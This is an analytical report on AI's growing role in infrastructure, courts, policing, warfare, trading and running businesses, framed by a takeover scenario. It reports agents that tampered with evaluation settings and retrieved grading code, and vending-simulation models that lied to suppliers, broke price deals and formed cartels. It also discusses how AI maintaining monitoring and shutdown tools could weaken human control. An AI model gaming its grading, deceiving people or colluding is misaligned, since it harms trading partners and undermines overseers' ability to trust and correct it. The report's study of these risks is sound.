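An AI system that maintains computing infrastructure, unlike one that runs a warehouse, has some power over the tools people use to control AI, because logs, passwords, tests, monitoring tools and the command that stops a program all depend on software. Christiano's example of a doctored login program was an attack on one of these tools.

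In a milder incident in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. By the company's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that training runs on, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

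The agents had targeted the grading, as the argument from training on outcomes would predict, but this doesn't show that they wanted wider control. The shutdown worked because people still held the controls and could find out what the agents had done. People would be less able to do either if agents also maintained the shutdown system and wrote the monitoring tools, and other copies of the same model reviewed the changes. People would still control the electricity supply and spare parts, but they would have to notice that something was wrong before they thought to use that control.

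## How far do AI systems handle litigation, policing and war?

People still make most of the formal decisions in courts, police forces and armies, but AI increasingly selects the information they see. It finds documents for lawyers, picks faces out of a crowd for police officers and ranks targets for air forces. These institutions matter more to the takeover argument than their share of the economy suggests, because people use them to make others comply. If a company refused to switch off a dangerous AI system, a government would need a court order and officers to enforce it.

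### A lawsuit, stage by stage

AI now has some part in every stage of a lawsuit, though how much varies widely between firms and courts.

| Stage | What AI can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Take down the client's account, sort papers, flag deadlines | Decide whether to accept the case |
| Research | Find and summarise statutes and earlier cases | Check that they exist and support the argument |
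| Document review | Sort thousands or millions of files by relevance | Set the criteria and check samples |
| Drafting | Write first versions of letters, claims and briefs | Edit them, sign them and answer for them |
| Settlement | Estimate likely outcomes and draft offers | Accept or refuse |
| Hearing | Transcribe and search the record | Question witnesses and address the judge |
| Judgment | Summarise the filings and sometimes help with the draft | Decide the case |

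Document review for lawsuits comes closest to being run by AI. In a large case, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, which may mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a model trained on those labels ranks the rest. The team reads down the ranking to a cut-off, then checks a random sample from below it to estimate how many relevant documents it missed. American courts have accepted this method since 2012. Nobody reads most of the documents below the cut-off, so the model in effect decides that they are irrelevant.

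A few firms let AI do much more of a case. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software writes the reminder, the formal demand and the claim. The client has to approve each step, named solicitors remain responsible, and the software can't propose case law, because the regulator considered that too prone to error. This is litigation, but many small debt claims depend on an invoice and a date. Christiano had in mind complicated litigation, where someone has to decide which argument to lead with and which witnesses to believe.

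Arbitration could change faster than the courts, since the parties agree by contract on who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. It analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, corrects if necessary and signs. Some countries wouldn't let an AI replace the human arbitrator. French law on domestic arbitration, for instance, requires the arbitrator to be a natural person.

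Judges also use AI, sometimes without knowing it. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity on draft rulings, which the courts issued with serious errors. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and both judges withdrew the rulings.

### Invented citations

Language models can hallucinate, producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. In court papers, these are often citations to cases that do not exist. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December, with roughly 90% of the decisions from that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to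 the legal software company Vaquill AI. The list had tripled in less than ten months, growing by about five cases a day.

That growth probably reflects wider use and closer checking as well as carelessness. Courts receive millions of filings a year, so the count is a poor measure of how often legal AI gets things wrong. Tests are more informative, though published results lag behind the latest models. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools look up real legal documents before they answer, but they can still misdescribe what they find. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on legal research questions, against 69% for lawyers working without AI. An AI tool can therefore outscore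 the average lawyer on these questions and still make a kind of mistake that few lawyers would make unaided.

Courts have responded to false AI citations by punishing the lawyers who sign the filings. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a penalty. In Delaware a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility. Florida now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

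These cases are useful evidence about human approval. Every filing had a person behind it who could have looked up the citation in minutes. Opponents often caught the mistakes instead, because a lawsuit gives them a strong reason to look.

The law also reserves certain acts for licensed people. In England and Wales, only authorised lawyers may conduct litigation or argue in court for someone else, with limited exceptions. American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, and a company generally can't appear in a US federal court without a lawyer. But people may usually represent themselves, and they can have an AI system write every word they file. A lawyer may also adopt an AI system's entire argument after checking it. These rules keep a person's name on the case, but an AI system could still be directing it.

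### Policing and enforcement

London's Metropolitan Police parks vans with cameras in busy streets, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist. When it finds a likely match, officers look at the pictures and decide whether to stop the person. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and counted 10 false alerts. Officers consider only the people the software flags, much as software at Amazon's Kent warehouse selects each item an employee takes next.

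Human checks can also fail in policing. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software matched a blurry still from a shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

Benefit agencies have sometimes fully automated their decisions with little or no AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 decisions that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. By then the state had seized wages and tax refunds. The software applied rules that people had written, so, like a welding robot, it doesn't belong on the scale. But this case shows that an agency may hand enforcement over to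 a system long before the system is good enough to do the job.

In fraud detection, machine learning usually only ranks payments or tax returns so that investigators know where to look first. The US Treasury credited it with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year.

People's ability to contest such decisions depends heavily on where they live. European Union law restricts significant decisions made by machines alone, and where it permits them, people can generally ask for a human to step in. The EU's AI Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. The United States has no general equivalent, so people there rely on lawsuits and the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Michigan's claimants won a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions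 stopped. People also have to find out that software was involved before they can challenge it, which is hard if it was only used to choose whom to investigate.

Christiano expected AI systems to do even normal law enforcement, because people would be too slow to follow what was happening. That reason already applies to hacking and online fraud, but much less to burglary or assault, where the offender still acts at human speed.

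### Choosing targets in war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented case of AI in targeting. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intelligence reports to identify and rank possible targets. Claude added a layer of reasoning to Maven, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Military staff review the recommendations before a strike. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

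Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every minute and a half. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the targets beforehand. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that the time people have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

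On the first day a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, which have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so it is unclear how much each contributed. People under pressure have made comparable errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

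Some older evidence comes from Somalia, where the US military tried early versions of AI targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm rose when AI was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise could have other causes, such as a change in the kind of strikes, but it counts against the claim that AI makes bombing more precise. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision.

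People also decided what the war was for, and AI did little to help them with that. By July Cooper had reported that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. Christiano's 2019 post raises a similar worry about goals that are easy to measure. Maven could help commanders raise the number of targets struck, but nobody had a comparable measure of whether the strikes were winning the war.

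### Why Christiano expects AI to fight wars

Christiano gave two reasons. Decisions in war come quickly, and at least one side often makes the conflict complicated on purpose.

The older reason for automating weapons is speed. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would have only seconds to react. Those guns follow fixed programs, but the same reasoning applies to learned models, since a side that waits for an officer to decide will lose an exchange with a side whose system reacts in a second.

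The other reason is enemy interference, which includes decoys, camouflage, false signals and jamming. Jamming has a particularly direct effect on human control, because a drone that loses its radio link can't receive human approval. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Ukraine's security service said that pilots flew the drones remotely, and that drones that lost the signal switched to AI and followed a planned route.

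Both reasons are strong for missile defence, drones under jamming and cyberattacks, but weaker for much of what Maven did in Iran. Buildings don't move, so an air force can usually take another hour to check whether one is a school. Surprise may justify a fast first day, but not the same pace for weeks. Deception is also partly a reason not to rely on AI, since an enemy who knows how a model recognises a tank can design a decoy to fool it, and a human analyst may then be the better judge. Still, commanders who believe that speed wins wars will want AI to make decisions even when they have time to decide themselves.

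### The rules on human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot, but it does require that they allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

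The directive doesn't apply to cyber operations or to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't appear to cover software like Maven, which recommends targets for weapons to hit. It binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the United States had no government-wide policy covering the CIA, police or border forces. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) says that some weapons could already operate with full autonomy and that only policy keeps them under closer human control.

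On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft law that would require a way for people to supervise and stop these systems, along with records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to choose nuclear targets. But it urges the military to use autonomous weapons as much as it can.

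Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon also plans a new headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, with a first operating capability due by 1 October 2027. The European Union's AI Act does not counter this trend, because it excludes defence.

### The dispute over Claude

AI companies have also tried to limit how their systems are used. Anthropic's contracts ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and on 26 February Anthropic refused to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The bombing of Iran began two days later, with Claude inside Maven. In March Hegseth declared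 Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

Courts have split over the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform military functions (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government was worried about a model whose behaviour depends on someone else's choices. A misaligned model would raise the same problem,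 except that its developer might not know about it either.

The episode also tests how dependent the military has become. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's technology chief was saying that 90% of its classified AI work had left Anthropic. So people could still move most work off a model in the most sensitive part of the state within about six months. The rest was harder to move. The Air Force told contractors to purge Anthropic's software by 1 September, then told them to disregard the instruction for now. Officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with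 other companies' models, so the episode doesn't show whether it could do without AI.

### The three fields on the scale

| | Typical use | Furthest use | Who is placed to catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | AI assists | AI acts and people review results, in document review | The other side, the judge, an appeal court |
| Policing and enforcement | AI assists | AI acts and people review results, in deciding which faces or cases to ignore | The person accused, if they learn that software was involved |
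| War | AI assists, or people approve its recommendations | AI acts and people review results, in drones that have lost their link | Military investigators, often in secret |

AI use is furthest along in war, where outsiders also have the least chance to correct a mistake. A litigant who receives an invented citation can expose it within days, while the families in Minab had no hearing before the strike and still have no published explanation nine months later. Litigation, like war, can be made complex on purpose. A company can overwhelm its opponent with documents, which is one reason lawyers need software to read them.

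AI systems have not clearly reached the highest level, at which no person could check their decisions, in litigation, policing or war. For example, an investigator with Maven's inputs could still establish that a building was a school. Cyber operations seem more likely to reach that level first, because attack and defence can both run at machine speed and intruders hide their tracks. The Pentagon's directive also excludes cyber operations.

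## How much trading and investing do AI systems do?

Computer programs make a large share of the trades on the world's big stock exchanges, and at some specialist firms nearly all the trading programs use learned models to predict prices. But people still decide where most of the money goes, and regulators report little trading by AI agents that choose investments by themselves. Christiano's picture of AI making most trades is therefore much closer to reality than his picture of AI running most investment firms.

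People use the phrase "AI trading" for three kinds of software:

- **Execution algorithms** carry out a decision that someone has already made. A pension fund that wants a million shares would push up the price with one huge order, so a program splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. Traditional versions follow fixed rules.
- **Predictive models** learn from past data to estimate where a price is heading, often only moments ahead. Other software turns the estimates into orders.
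- **AI agents** built on language models can read the news, form a view of a company, decide how much to buy and place the order.

### What regulators count

Public statistics don't follow these divisions. Most count high-frequency trading, in which firms use computers to place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. These firms may use fixed rules, learned models or both.

Japan has the best recent figures because high-speed traders there must register. The Financial Services Agency's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) covers 55 registered firms, which place about 75% of new share orders in Tokyo but account for about a third of trading by value. They constantly withdraw and replace their orders as prices move.

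Figures for other markets are older. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's. *ESMA* (2014), a note by the law firm CMS, shows that the European range comes from a sample of 100 stocks in May 2013. The Bank for International Settlements estimated execution algorithms' share of currency trading in 2020.

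| Market | What the figure counts | Share of trading | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo shares | High-speed traders | 32–37% | 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Osaka futures and options | High-speed traders | 33–52% | 2024 to mid-2025 |
| US shares | High-frequency trading | Just over half | 2014 or later |
| European shares | High-frequency trading | 24–43% | 2013 |
| Currencies for immediate delivery | Execution algorithms | 10–20% | 2020 |

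None of these figures separates learned models from fixed rules. The best evidence on this distinction comes from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, which in 2023 studied four large proprietary traders, firms that trade with their own money. According to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, 80% to 100% of their algorithms for widely traded instruments, such as shares and futures, relied on machine learning. If all high-frequency traders in Europe resembled these four, learned models would inform roughly a fifth to two-fifths of European share trading. This estimate is crude because it uses trading data from 2013 and the AFM counted algorithms instead of trades. Banks seem to use machine learning less. According to Global Trading, a trade publication, most algorithmic trading at banks and large market makers still follows fairly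 transparent rules.

AI agents probably do a very small share of trading. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) described fully autonomous trading by agents as "not widespread" and usually subject to approvals designed by people. The European Securities and Markets Authority asked financial firms about their AI use in the third quarter of 2025. Its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses, of which only 10 were algorithmic trading and 3 were high-frequency trading. Firms said 5% of all the uses had no human in the loop.

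However, ESMA's trading counts are less informative than they seem. Nearly 44% of the firms that answered were in Portugal or Malta, and only eight were in the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest high-frequency traders are based. Also, a firm that uses one system to make millions of trades a day may report it as a single use.

Private investors' use of AI is even harder to measure, because brokers can't always tell whether a person or an AI agent chose an order. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who write trading programs with AI's help or let AI agents manage their share portfolios.

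### Inside an investment firm

When a firm that manages pension savings considers buying shares in a battery maker, its analysts read the company's accounts, listen to its managers and compare it with competitors. Language models can summarise much of this material, and other models search for clues in unusual data, such as satellite images or social media posts. In a 2024 survey that AFM cites, 43% of investment managers used AI to bring such data into their models.

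A portfolio manager then decides how much to buy, given what else the fund owns. Software may propose an amount, but ESMA's survey found only 19 uses of AI in portfolio optimisation and 20 in managing portfolio risk. Risk staff set limits, such as no more than 3% of the fund in any one company, and a program blocks orders that break them, a job suited to fixed rules.

AI has the most independence in executing trades. A learned model can compare exchanges, choose where to send each piece of an order, and trade faster or slower as the market changes. No one approves the pieces individually, so this work is at the third level of the scale, where AI acts and people review the results.

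After the trade, the firm has to settle it by exchanging cash for shares, check for signs of misconduct and report to regulators. AI can predict which trades are likely to fail to settle. Penalties for such failures on the EU's main settlement platform averaged more than €52 million a month in 2024. Clients may use AI chatbots. Chatbots made up 86 of the uses in ESMA's survey, but only two uses were automated advisers, which recommend or pick investments.

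Research, portfolio choice and client relations are therefore mostly at the first level, where AI assists. The survey is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. But 45% of the firms were neither using AI nor developing uses for it at the time.

### Funds that leave the decisions to models

Some funds let machine learning choose their investments. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, combines predictions from models that outside data scientists submit. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that it manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier. It lost about 17% in 2023 and gained about 25% in 2024. In 2024, Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, opened a fund with nearly $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning for its decisions.

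Both are tiny compared with the world's listed companies, which the World Federation of Exchanges valued at $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025. China's quantitative ("quant") funds, which choose investments with statistical models, are a larger example. They manage more than 2.6 trillion yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Quantum Funds Surge in Popularity as AI Outperforms Human Traders* (2026). That is about a third of the country's hedge fund industry. The same article reports that these funds beat human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points in 2025, and that one leading firm, Lingjun, averaged returns of over 70%.

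These results are from one good year, and a quant fund may use simple formulas as well as modern AI. In February 2024, China's exchanges suspended Lingjun from trading for three days because it had sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within one minute. Lingjun has since tightened its risk controls and now monitors its trading in real time.

American hedge funds have used AI to inform their trades for decades, according to a Senate Homeland Security Committee report (2024), so a fund that advertises AI may not be doing anything very new. Even where a model picks every share, people generally choose its data, set its limits and can switch it off.

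### What happens when language models trade

A trader can make money simply because the whole market rises. Investors call this part of the return beta. Alpha is the part that comes from skill. Testing language models for alpha is difficult because a model asked to trade through the crash of 2020 may have been trained on accounts of it.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tried to deal with this by hiding company names and dates. Six models traded the 56 largest US stocks in simulations of three market periods, and no model's picks did better than random stocks from the same sectors. All six lost less than the market in 2022, but only because they held less stock. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the market in 2020 by favouring fast-growing companies.

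Live tests avoid the problem because models can't already know future prices. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which used US stocks and prediction markets, found that models that ranked highly as chatbots did not necessarily trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs in stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that the design affected results more than the choice of model. *LiveMACE* (2026) had five models trade 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies with pretend money for about 30 days. Their scores for following trading rules ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 out of 1, which suggests that instructions alone would not reliably enforce risk limits.

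The largest record of trading by LLM agents comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3,505 agents that customers funded with real money in the form of cryptocurrency. For 21 days in February and March, the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value rests almost entirely on their popularity. Only 16.2% of the agents made a profit. Human traders might have done badly too, because the platform charged 2.3% on every swap and regularly eliminated the weakest token.

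A second group of agents, most of which used pretend money, made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for people trading small amounts on the same exchange. The agents usually borrowed to make their bets five times larger, however much the price was moving. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, they worked out how far the price could move before they lost their stake, and then bet the same amount anyway. The simulation ignored some of the costs of real trading, so the losses would probably have been worse with real money. Barton and colleagues work for the company that built the platform, which makes these unflattering results easier to believe.

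Most of these tests used models weaker than today's best. Failing to beat the market also probably would not stop firms from handing investment over to AI. Most professional managers fail to beat it too, and an AI system that matched them at a fraction of the cost would still be attractive.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading programs caused serious trouble before modern AI. On 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. According to a report two US regulators published that September, the company's execution algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

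High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes and a further 1.7% in 15 seconds. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by the end of the half hour. US prosecutors later blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders he didn't intend to complete. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause mattered.

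Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software switched on an old program that Knight had stopped using years before. That program no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more, turning 212 customer orders into over four million trades. Not knowing the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old program there as well. The losses stopped only when they disconnected the system.

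These programs followed fixed rules that people could read, yet Knight's staff still took most of an hour to stop theirs. The exchange's pause worked in seconds because it didn't depend on anyone knowing what was wrong. Similar safeguards should work for learned models too, but only against problems that move prices suddenly.

### Learning to keep prices favourable

Programs can also cause harm slowly. In a well-known 2020 experiment by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, simulated sellers set prices by trial and error. Each program's reward was its own profit. It could see past prices but couldn't communicate with its competitors, and nobody told it to cooperate. The programs still learned what economists call tacit collusion. They charged well above the competitive price, and when the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all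 of them gradually returned to the high price.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Their programs had private information about what an asset was worth and could profit by trading on it. If they all traded aggressively, the price would quickly reflect what they knew and the profits would vanish. The programs learned to hold back. In calm markets, they did so because an aggressive trade set off aggressive trading by the others, which made it unprofitable. In noisy markets, they held back without needing any strategy. Each program stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, and they all made this mistake because they learned by the same method.

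Simulated programs can play the same simple game for an enormous number of rounds, whereas real markets change and newcomers can undercut established firms. There is some evidence from real markets outside finance. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

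The AFM describes a related danger called spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others about demand. A program with shares to sell might learn that placing buy orders first raises the price, and so earn more without any concept of having deceived anyone. Christiano saw this risk in training on outcomes, and in trading the outcome is unusually easy to measure. A manager who reviewed only the daily profit would think the program was doing well.

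### Many firms, few models

Financial-stability bodies worry about many firms relying on the same AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that common technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether alone or in groups. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April the Bank said it was testing for herding, in which AI agents all sell at once and deepen a market fall. By June the Bank was also researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026).

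Barton and colleagues' memecoin traders are a small real example of herding. All of them used the same Chinese language model. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour, and the agents' portfolios grew more alike over the three weeks. The shared model may not be the main cause, because human memecoin buyers follow crowds too and there was no comparison group with a mix of models. In the platform's later group, agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the token ranked third on a list of recent risers as the one ranked fourth, because the screen showed only the top three. Agents using different models might well herd too if they were all shown the same screen.

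Shared information can move much larger markets. In April 2025 a false post on X claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM treats this as an example of trading models amplifying a rumour, but news organisations also repeated the claim, so it is unclear how much of the swing trading programs caused.

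In ESMA's survey, 47% of firms named Microsoft as their main outside provider of AI services and 20% named OpenAI. This is strong evidence that an outage at one provider could disrupt many firms at once, but weaker evidence that the firms would make the same trades. Firms can use one provider's model for quite different jobs, and 43% of the models in the survey were built in-house.

Regulators don't yet have the data to determine how much trading and investing AI systems do. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, said in October 2025 that market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers were particularly difficult to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In June 2026 the Board proposed 12 practices for firms that use AI, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. They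 include human oversight and attention to concentration among suppliers, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

### Who decides what gets built

Investment matters to Christiano's scenario because it determines which factories, power stations and data centres will exist in ten years. An AI system that controlled enough investment could shape the physical economy without operating any machines, and each step would look like an ordinary purchase.

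Making most trades would not let AI systems run most of the economy. When someone buys a share on an exchange, the money usually goes to another investor, not to the company. High-frequency trading firms often hold a share for less than a day and have little interest in what the company does. Companies fund new projects from profits, bank loans, bonds, new shares and venture capital. Existing shares matter mainly because their price affects how cheaply a company can raise more money and because shareholders vote to elect the directors.

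Lenders, fund managers and company boards have the most say over what gets built, and AI still mostly assists them. If that changed, the effects might be hard to notice. In the AFM's most pessimistic scenario, capital flows towards whatever autonomous models can most easily optimise and turn into profit, which closely resembles Christiano's 2019 worry about measurable goals. Savers could still withdraw their money, but they would first have to realise that it was funding the wrong things despite earning good returns.

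Shareholder voting may be among the first of these powers to shift to AI systems. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages trillions of dollars, stopped using outside firms for advice on shareholder votes at US companies and began using an in-house AI tool to help.

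## Can AI systems run a whole business without people?

No public test has shown an AI system running an ordinary business at a profit without people. Agents have kept a small office shop going while people did the physical work, but in other trials they lost money or billed strangers. In separate tests, the best models now complete about 20% of a varied set of freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% in late 2025.

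In Christiano's scenario, AI systems run most investment firms and design and operate factories. Besides completing assigned tasks, running a business means deciding which tasks are worth doing, noticing when one has gone wrong and staying solvent for years.

### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office chat system. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

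Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and gave Claudius a boss, an AI agent called Seymour Cash that set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop began to make money. Because the model had also changed, it is hard to tell how much the boss contributed.

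The shop still depended on people at Andon Labs to handle its logistics. Its customers worked at an AI company and probably tried harder than most shoppers to trick an AI shopkeeper, so an ordinary shop might have lost less money.

A similar pair of agents, a shopkeeper and a chief executive, did worse at a newspaper's offices. According to Futurism, they started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs has since tried using agents to manage physical shops. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that one called Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (less than $5,000), but doesn't give its overall profit or loss.

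### A simulated year of vending

Researchers can repeat a simulation many times, which they can't easily do with a real shop. In Andon Labs' benchmark, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with hostile suppliers and late deliveries. The score is the average of five runs, according to the guide *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year.

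In a version that Andon Labs reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the $63,000 estimate, but competing machines on the same street can't each earn as much as one could alone.

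The models' conduct was worse than their bookkeeping. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three models keep to a minimum price, then soon sold below it. Two months earlier, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, had largely stopped using such tactics, so newer models are not steadily becoming more honest.

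Christiano feared that training on outcomes would lead to this kind of behaviour, but the evidence here is limited because a model that recognises it is in a simulation may treat lying as part of a game, as a person would in poker.

### Three days with $300

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a trial with real money and real strangers. Each of seven models got $300 in a bank account, a Mac mini, an email address and a way to take card payments. Each had 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

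None of the agents earned anything from a customer. The only payment was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. They spent about $360 of their money, and the models cost around $2,800 to run.

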